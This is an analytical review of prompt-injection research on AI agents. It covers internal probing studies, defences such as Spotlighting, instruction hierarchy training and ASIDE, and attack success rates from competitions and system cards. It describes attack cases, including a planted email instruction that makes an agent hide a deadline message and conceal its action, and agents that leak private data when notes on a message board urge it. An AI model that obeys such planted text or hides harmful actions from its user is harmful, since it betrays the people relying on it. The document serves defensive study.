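The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison between prompt injection and scams. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because companies can educate people about scams, whereas only OpenAI can supply a technical fix for its agent. That is a fair point about who should bear the burden, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's approach of training the agent cannot work.

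A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the clerk is in a much better position than the agent. She knows that the letter came by post and that the manager is standing at her desk, and no wording in the letter can change that. After three odd letters in a week she will be suspicious of the fourth, while an agent that starts every task afresh has no memory of the first three. A swindler who learns how to fool her has fooled only one clerk, but copies of a model respond to the same text in much the same way, so one successful attack may work on every customer's agent.

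Companies ask for a second signature on large payments so that they don't rely on the clerk's judgement alone. Similarly, the software around the agent can provide some of what the agent lacks. David C recommends logging tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them.

The comparison shows that a system without a boundary can become reliable enough to be useful, but it gives much less reason to expect that training alone will make an agent as reliable as the clerk.

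### Whether models represent the difference

David C writes that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". This describes the model's output. While computing it, the model may still work out whether a passage is an instruction to follow or data to process, since this helps it predict what comes next.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in small open models. Their main model, Qwen-2.5-7B, has 7 billion parameters and passes every token through 28 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers that represents the token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one property from those numbers.

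Each prompt asked the model either to execute the command that followed, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", or to summarise it as a note. Half of the prompts put the command in quotation marks. With 60 commands and six sets of phrasings, there were 1,440 prompts. In the strictest test, the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training the probe, so a probe that had only learned to detect quotation marks would fail.

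Given one random instruction and one random piece of data, the probe ranked them correctly 92% of the time in both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 51%, which is about chance. On an easier test with unfamiliar templates, probes reached perfect accuracy as early as layer 4 in both models.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the signal affects what the model does. They used 100 pairs of prompts, one asking for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They copied the part of the model's internal state that lay along the "role direction", the direction that separates instructions from data, from one run into the other. Up to layer 16, this never changed the chosen tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Copying everything except that part changed it in only 4% to 7%. The difference between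 instructions and data can therefore be read from the internal state many layers before edits along the same direction have much effect.

In this experiment, the two prompts in each pair differ in which tool the user wants, not in whether anyone authorised the command. The result shows that changes along this direction affect tool choice, but not that the model normally uses the direction when it follows a command.

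Tests on attacked agents add to the doubt. On 240 attacks in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, damping the role direction barely changed the attack success rate (34.6% before, 33.8% after). A different direction, found by comparing hijacked runs with runs that resisted, lowered the rate to 21.2%. But directions found for one source of text worked poorly on others, and the edit didn't help in a test of adaptive attacks on Llama (26.3% before, 27.4% after).

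The same paper includes a small comparison of model sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 27.1% |

Larger Qwen models were not safer. The smallest may have scored better on safety partly because it was less capable, since it got only 75% of the harmless tasks right and probably failed some of the planted ones too. The drop from 47.0% to 42.5% is weak evidence of a real difference, because the margin of error on it would be about 6 points even with 480 independent prompts per model, and because the researchers had to compress the largest model's parameters to fit it on their hardware. Llama did much better than the Qwen model of about the same size, so something other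 than size matters, possibly the training.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that writing style can outweigh role tags in chat models. Role tags are markers that the developer's software adds to show whether a passage comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. The researchers trained probes on identical passages in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then labelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In all four models tested, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user.

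This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% in the group where the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly.

These findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues used prompts with undisguised commands, whereas Ye and colleagues used text whose style conflicted with its label. Models seem to represent the difference between instructions and data, but they infer it partly from cues that an attacker can write. David C is right that models do not enforce the difference, but his claim that the technology "inherently does not distinguish" the two is too strong.

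Ye and colleagues call the failure structural, but they tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, all trained in the usual way. Their experiments therefore cannot rule out that different training would teach a model to give the tag more weight.

### Marking the data in the prompt

Researchers have tried to separate instructions from data by changing the prompt, the training or the model's design. The figures below come from tests of different models against different attacks, so they don't show which method works best.

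| Method | What changes | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (words marked) | Prompt only | about 50% | 3.1% |
| Instruction hierarchy (IH-Challenge) | Training only | 36.2% | 11.8% |
| ASIDE, text tasks | Design, then ordinary training | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| ASIDE, unfamiliar prompts | Design, then ordinary training | 45% | 36% |

Spotlighting requires the fewest resources of these defenses. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. The developer can put markers around the untrusted text, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which writes any data in a limited set of characters. In the prompt, the developer explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

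The figures in the table are for GPT-3.5-Turbo summarising documents with marked words. Markers at the beginning and end only halved the attack success rate, while encoding brought it to zero. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse at ordinary tasks on encoded text, though GPT-4 could handle it. Each of the 1,000 test documents contained a simple attack meant to make the model answer with a single keyword, and an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely.

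Hines and colleagues also suggest changing the marker at random for every request. With *N* possible characters and a marker of length *k*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*^*k*, or about 1 in 24 million for 30 characters and a length of 5. This is a mathematical bound, like the one for encryption keys, but it limits only the chance that an attacker forges the marker. The model may still obey text that is correctly marked, and Spotlighting's poor results against adaptive attackers suggest that this is a serious weakness.

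*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google's version of Spotlighting, which inserts a marker every eight characters, worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction. If so, much of Spotlighting's effect comes from garbling the attack, and relatively little from telling the model which text to distrust.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

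*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, then any in tool output such as web pages. In the training examples, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise answers as it would have if it had never seen the instruction.

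Robustness rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack the researchers had left out of training. The second result suggests that the model had learned more than a list of attacks. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable" to powerful attacks.

The 2026 version uses a stronger teacher. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept writing new attacks as the defender improved. They define the ranking precisely. Let *B* be the set of responses that satisfy every instruction so far, starting from the top, and let *C* be the set that satisfies the next instruction down. Then

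new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if some response satisfies both, and otherwise new *B* = *B*

In words, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher one.

Read literally, this rule blocks a planted instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the employee asks for a summary of the mail and a planted instruction says to forward a contract, the agent can do both, so the rule allows the forwarding unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to ignore every instruction in tool output, but an agent that does so cannot act on legitimate requests in the mail either. The rule's effectiveness is limited by how well the company specifies what emails may ask for.

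The training worked well for its intended purpose. The table's figures come from people who adapted their attacks to the model, and their attacks failed 88.2% of the time after the training, up from 63.8%. Mathematics and science scores held steady, but users' preference for the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40 on the researchers' scale.

Researchers are still refining the training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to generate the preferred and rejected answers by running small Python programs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and likens it to the "no write up" rule in computer security, under which a lower-ranked source may not alter a higher-ranked one. An operating system enforces that rule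 by refusing the operation, whereas training only makes a violation less likely.

### A separate embedding for data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it. The word "forward" normally gets the same embedding in the employee's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context which one is an instruction. *ASIDE* rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, so nothing an attacker writes can undo the rotation.

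The model then needs training to use the difference. Zverev and colleagues trained it on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none of them attacks, and trained standard versions of the same models on the same data for comparison. ASIDE scored 12 to 44 points higher than the standard design on a test of whether models execute a stray instruction in the instruction part of the input but not in the data part. The gains therefore come from the design rather than from practice against attacks.

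A further experiment supports the causal claim. When the researchers gave the planted instructions in an ASIDE model their normal, unrotated embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often.

However, nearly all of the average improvement on the unfamiliar prompts came from two of the six models. Qwen 3 8B went from 45.3% to 7.6% and Mistral 7B from 24.3% to 10.8%. The other four changed by less than five percentage points, and one of them got worse. All six models were small, and the tests used single exchanges and existing benchmarks rather than long agent tasks or attackers who adapt to the rotation.

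An earlier design called ISE shows that labelling the tokens is not enough. It adds a learned offset to the embedding of every data token, which is also a mark that attackers can't forge. A probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers the separation fell to about the level of a standard model. ISE gave little or no protection on average. With ASIDE, the separation stayed higher throughout.

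A parameterised query labels the value as data in a way nobody can forge, and it also prevents the database from running that value as a command. ASIDE provides the label but doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in the labelled text. The later layers' use of the label still depends on training, and the rotated text can still influence every token the model produces.

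## Prompt injection rates on the leading agents, 2025 to 2026

The agents that companies use every day rely on training and on safeguards outside the model to resist planted instructions. In tests from 2026, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded ranged from about 2% for the most resistant models to 94% for the least resistant. Many of these figures come from one company, Gray Swan, and depend a good deal on how it collects its attacks.

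### The competition behind the benchmark

In the 2025 contest that Zou and colleagues describe, planted instructions worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan turned that contest into a benchmark, but Claude models stayed at or near the maximum score for several releases, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition covering only planted instructions.

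Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. The models handled tasks such as email, shopping or home controls in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15 and operated a computer by mouse and keyboard in 8. The participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several developers of the tested models.

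In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant for urgent messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in a marketing email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. Gray Swan says earlier research largely ignored this kind of concealment.

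The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowers these rates by excluding attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but its reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only about 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its 0.5% success rate. The 2% figure is more relevant to a company whose contract has leaked, because the leak matters even if the agent's reply reveals it.

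At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit in any model.

The participants had advantages that a real attacker rarely has. They saw the whole conversation before the agent read their text, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems to understate the models' vulnerability, because the concealment rule and the attempts of less experienced participants both lower the rates.

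As in the 2025 contest, attacks that succeeded against a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Models from different companies therefore share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because of how developers train models to follow instructions, but it could equally be because all these models read their input as a single stream of text.

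### Success within 15 attempts

The newer benchmark appears in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It has 28 new scenarios in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. From the attacks that participants found, the testers kept 1,130 that worked across many models, or about 40 per scenario.

The score is the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attacks succeeds. The list of attacks is fixed, so the test provides little evidence about adaptive attackers. All the models used extended thinking.

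| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Fifteen attempts succeeded against Sol 20% of the time. If attempts were independent, that rate would be 38%, so Sol's failures probably cluster in certain scenarios.

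With only 28 scenarios, the order at the top of the table could easily change. Opus 5's average of 2.0% amounts to about half a scenario, and Opus 4.8's 5.5% to about one and a half. If Opus 5 reliably failed in one more scenario, its average would rise by 3.6 points, level with Opus 4.8. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol amounts to five scenarios, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of tasks.

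### The same models on three surfaces

Anthropic also tested its models separately in coding, computer use and the web browser. In coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice and had 200 attempts in each scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training.

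The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% (8 of 40) | 0.39% (1 of 14) | 4.30% (15 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
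| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% (38 of 40) | 6.21% (9 of 14) | 17.8% (60 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.29% (6 of 40) | 6.04% (7 of 14) | 1.01% (7 of 129) |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

Attack success rates per attempt and per scenario can differ widely. In coding, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios.

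Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on every surface, by factors of about 8 to 13 with thinking on. In coding, some of that improvement may come from the test, because Anthropic tested the latest models with attacks that Shade had learned on earlier ones. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 would probably do better against it. Human attackers might do better still, since Anthropic finds them consistently better than automated systems at discovering new kinds of attack.

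In computer use, the attacker practised directly on the test scenarios, which makes the test stricter. But there were only 14 scenarios, so one broken scenario is compatible with a true share of up to 30%.

### Whether capability explains the differences

A more capable model does not always resist prompt injection better. Mythos 5 is one of Anthropic's most capable models, and Sonnet 5 is from its mid-range line. In the browser, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. In computer use, the rates were 0.82% for Mythos 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5.

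The browser result is solid, with attacks succeeding in 9 environments against one model and 71 against the other. The computer use result is weak, because attacks succeeded against each model in four of the 14 scenarios, and the models differ only in how often attacks worked there. But Mythos 5 also did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the change in ranking is probably real.

Anthropic released Opus 5 and Mythos 5 within about two months of each other and reports that they perform comparably on many tests of ability. In the browser, however, prompt injection attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. General ability is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the likelier cause is a difference in how Anthropic trained the two models. The system card does not identify the difference.

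Comparing the same model with and without thinking comes closer to a controlled experiment, because only the reasoning before it acts changes. With thinking, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, as expected if the failure is a capability limit. In the browser, it rose from 17.8% to 31.5%, and the number of broken environments rose from 60 to 81, too large a change to explain by chance. For Opus 5, thinking made little difference on any surface.

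Perhaps the testers' attacks happened to suit one mode better than the other. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that turning on thinking will protect its agent, even if it has done so in another kind of work.

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether more capable models were more robust by comparing 13 models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to resist attacks better, but the correlation of −0.31 was far from statistically significant. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could help a lot or hurt slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

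The link between capability and resistance to prompt injection looks stronger among models from one developer. In the competition, the rates were 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of its family, also resisted better than Terra and Luna. Models in one family tend to share much of their training, so capability may well account for some of these differences. But Sol scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and the ranking of Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 changes from one test to the next.

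Together, these results fit a training limit better than a capability limit. Greater capability may help a model apply what it learned in training about planted instructions, but it doesn't reliably make up for gaps in that training.

### What auto mode adds

Many of Anthropic's products run detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic calls these detectors probes. *Auto mode*, its strongest set of safeguards, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With safeguards on, Anthropic measured these rates for models that used thinking:

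| Model | Coding, with probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Probes alone cut the rate for Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. For Mythos 5 in coding, probes reduced the number of successful attempts from about 36 to about 33 out of 8,000, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. These changes are mostly noise because so few attempts succeeded.

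Auto mode helped much more. In the browser, it cut the attack success rate from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5 and from 31.5% to one success in 1,290 attempts for Opus 4.8. The models stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from the software around them. In this test, Mythos 5 behind auto mode was safer than Sonnet 5 on its own, even though Sonnet 5 is the far more robust model.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to beat the probes and the classifier independently, because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. Two independent layers that each stop 95% of attacks would together let through 0.25%, almost exactly the share that still got through for Opus 4.8. But Anthropic did not publish browser results for each layer alone, so nobody can check whether the layers fail independently. A single text designed to get past both layers would be a harder test of the claim.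 Anthropic does not report whether its testers tried this or could attack only the unprotected model.

The attack results also lack a matching count of legitimate tool calls that auto mode blocked. A classifier that blocked every tool call would also score zero, so a company needs both numbers to judge the safeguard.

### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can prove

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the zero rate as a sign that the biggest security flaw of AI agents may be gone, seven months after OpenAI said a full solution was unlikely. A zero in a sample is weaker evidence than it looks, and a short calculation shows how much doubt remains.

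Suppose a share *p* of all scenarios like these would give way to the attacker. The chance that *n* independent scenarios all hold is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 129, the bound is 2.3%. At that rate, a test of 129 scenarios would still record no successful attacks about one time in twenty. A company whose agents met 1,000 different scenarios of this kind could therefore see attacks succeed in as many as 23 without contradicting Anthropic's result. Testers would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

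The bound is based on the 129 scenarios because the ten attempts in each environment are too similar to count as independent. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23%. The zeros for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 don't tighten the bound, because those models faced the same 129 environments.

The calculation also assumes that the environments are a random sample of what the agent will meet in use, but Anthropic chose them by hand. It made sure that the agent always saw the attack, which makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing, where many planted instructions go unread. But the bound from the 129 clean results covers only attacks like those the testers tried, and sets no limit on the success rate of a new kind of attack. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also had attack success rates near zero before anyone adapted attacks to them.

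### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI reported a similar improvement six weeks after Anthropic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows resistance to indirect prompt injection rising from 96.23% to 99.79% of attempts, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The attacks in this test come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. A model trained against an attacker should do well against it, so the test may measure the effect of that training more than Astra's resistance to unfamiliar attackers.

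Gray Swan's external test shows a smaller gain. On 1,810 attacks from its competitions early in 2026, the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold reduction. The other test measures success per attempt, but that alone is unlikely to explain why it shows an 18-fold reduction. Gray Swan also tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, so part of the reduction may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

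Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different attack sets. Sol scored 20.0% on the 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's card and 27.0% on the 1,810 in OpenAI's. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion, it would be about 6% on Anthropic's set, still above Opus 5's, but this estimate is little better than a guess.

OpenAI ran another test that comes close to prompt injection. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where notes urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board to provoke this behaviour, which helps explain Sol's high rate. A single attack from Gray Swan's list succeeded against Sol only 3.1% of the time, so the same model can look fairly safe or highly vulnerable depending on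 where the instruction appears.

Newer models do not always resist attacks better. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, and adjusted the models' refusals in response. Jailbreaks come from the user rather than from planted text, so this doesn't prove that resistance to prompt injection got worse too. Even so, a company should repeat its own tests when a vendor replaces the model, even with a more capable one.

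### From 2% to 94% on one tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica, which drew on a TechCrunch report. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

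UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Claude models came close behind Gemini 4, and that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally did worse than closed ones. The gap may reflect how much effort each developer put into training against planted instructions, since publishing a model's parameters doesn't in itself make the model obey them. A closed model may also have filters running on the developer's servers, whereas a company that runs an open model on its own machines has only the safeguards it installs itself. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says such a company wants reasonable behaviour built into the model by default.

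Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. When they replayed the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. One generation later, Google's models led the tracker. The competition and the tracker are different tests, so their results can't be combined into one trend, but they suggest that a developer can fix a high rate without waiting for a new kind of model. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from training and how much from filters or greater ability.

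The same caution applies to the figures near 2%, which don't show that no model can score lower. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July and Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3% in December, but these are only two results, five months apart and possibly from different attacks. With so few scenarios, either figure could come from a single weakness that the next round of training removes.

### Comparing results from different developers

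Developers choose much of what the public learns about their models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed results, but according to VentureBeat, Google and Meta gave no prompt injection rate in their model cards as of mid-2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure different things. OpenAI's 99.79% is an average over single attacks from its own attacker, while Anthropic reports both single attempts and broken scenarios for each surface.

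Differences in safeguards make the comparison harder. In its benchmark table, Anthropic ran Claude models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include them. If they did, the comparison favoured the other companies' models, and Claude's lead would be larger than the table shows. In OpenAI's chart, safeguards probably gave the advantage to OpenAI's own new model.

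Gray Swan's role as an outside tester removes some of these problems. The company says that it pays for the tracker's public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection, which is evidence of its independence. After the competition, though, it gave developers the successful attacks on their own models so that they could improve them. This makes agents safer for users, but it also lets developers train on attacks much like those in the next benchmark. A model's score may then rise faster than its resistance to attackers who have never entered a competition. New scenarios in each round only partly solve this problem.

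The choice of attacks can also put a model at a disadvantage. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the benchmark isn't directly comparable with the others, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

A test by another vendor found much higher failure rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, an AI safety company with a commercial interest in such results, and different rules for what counts as a failure could explain much of the gap. Still, the scenarios resemble office work more closely than many in Gray Swan's competition do. A company that wants to know how its email agent will behave would learn more by running a few hundred attacks on its own set-up than from any developer's published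 rate.

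## What size, thinking time and adversarial training do for robustness

Released models usually differ in size, training and safeguards at once, so comparing their attack success rates cannot show how much each factor contributes. Researchers can separate these effects better in smaller, open models, because they can change one factor and keep the rest the same. But the attacks in these experiments are often much simpler than those a company's email agent would face.

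### Larger models without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked two families of models. The ten Pythia models range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and share a design and training data, so they differ in little besides size. The Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are newer and more capable, but less is known about their training.

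The researchers turned the models into classifiers that decide, for instance, whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. An automated attacker then added a few tokens to each text to try to change the model's answer. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly, which excluded a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the task of identifying the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed.

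Size did help consistently in one test, in which Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful questions. Those models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks against three sizes of Qwen2.5. Increasing model size alone did not consistently improve robustness, while giving the attacker more computing power reliably improved the attacks.

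### Adversarial training and the attacker's budget

In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the model and trains it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard formula. The developer looks for the model *f* that minimises

average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *t* in *T* of loss(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ]

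Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer, and *T* is the set of changes an attacker can make without changing the correct answer. For each input, the formula picks the change that does the most damage, and training reduces that damage. The weak point is *T*, because nobody can list in advance everything an attacker might write.

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

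Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust. Each round cost more, though, so smaller models reached the same robustness with less computation.

The researchers also compared the two sides' budgets. Suppose the defender spends *D* on adversarial training and the attacker needs to spend *A* to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

*A* = *c* · *D*^*s*

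with *s* below 1. If both sides double their spending, the attacker has twice the old budget but needs only 2^*s* times as much to stay at 2%, so the success rate rises. With *s* = 0.5, an invented value, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

The attacker therefore gained more from computing power than the defender did at every model size tested. But *c* rose with model size, and if that continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and the largest model they trained adversarially had 12 billion parameters.

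Attacking a large model takes more compute partly because running it takes more compute. Undefended Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of attack steps to break, but each step used more compute on a larger model. The extra compute would not deter a stranger who emails a company's agent, because the company pays to run it.

In a last experiment, the researchers took models they had trained on attacks at the end of the text and tested them with the attack nine tenths of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the attack came at the beginning, much further from its position in training, no model of any size resisted it reliably, although the researchers ran this more compute-intensive test only once.

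### Why larger search rankers were easier to fool

Greater size can make a model more vulnerable to planted instructions. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that order search results by relevance. In one experiment, a model compared two documents. The researchers then added an instruction to the document it had rejected and had the model compare the two again. A "direct command" told the model to pick that document, and a "new criterion" redefined relevance.

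| Model | Parameters | Direct command succeeded | New criterion succeeded | Ranking quality without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 61.2% | 38.2% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 95.5% | 91.6% | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 99.1% | 70.9% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 99.9% | 75.3% | 0.55 |
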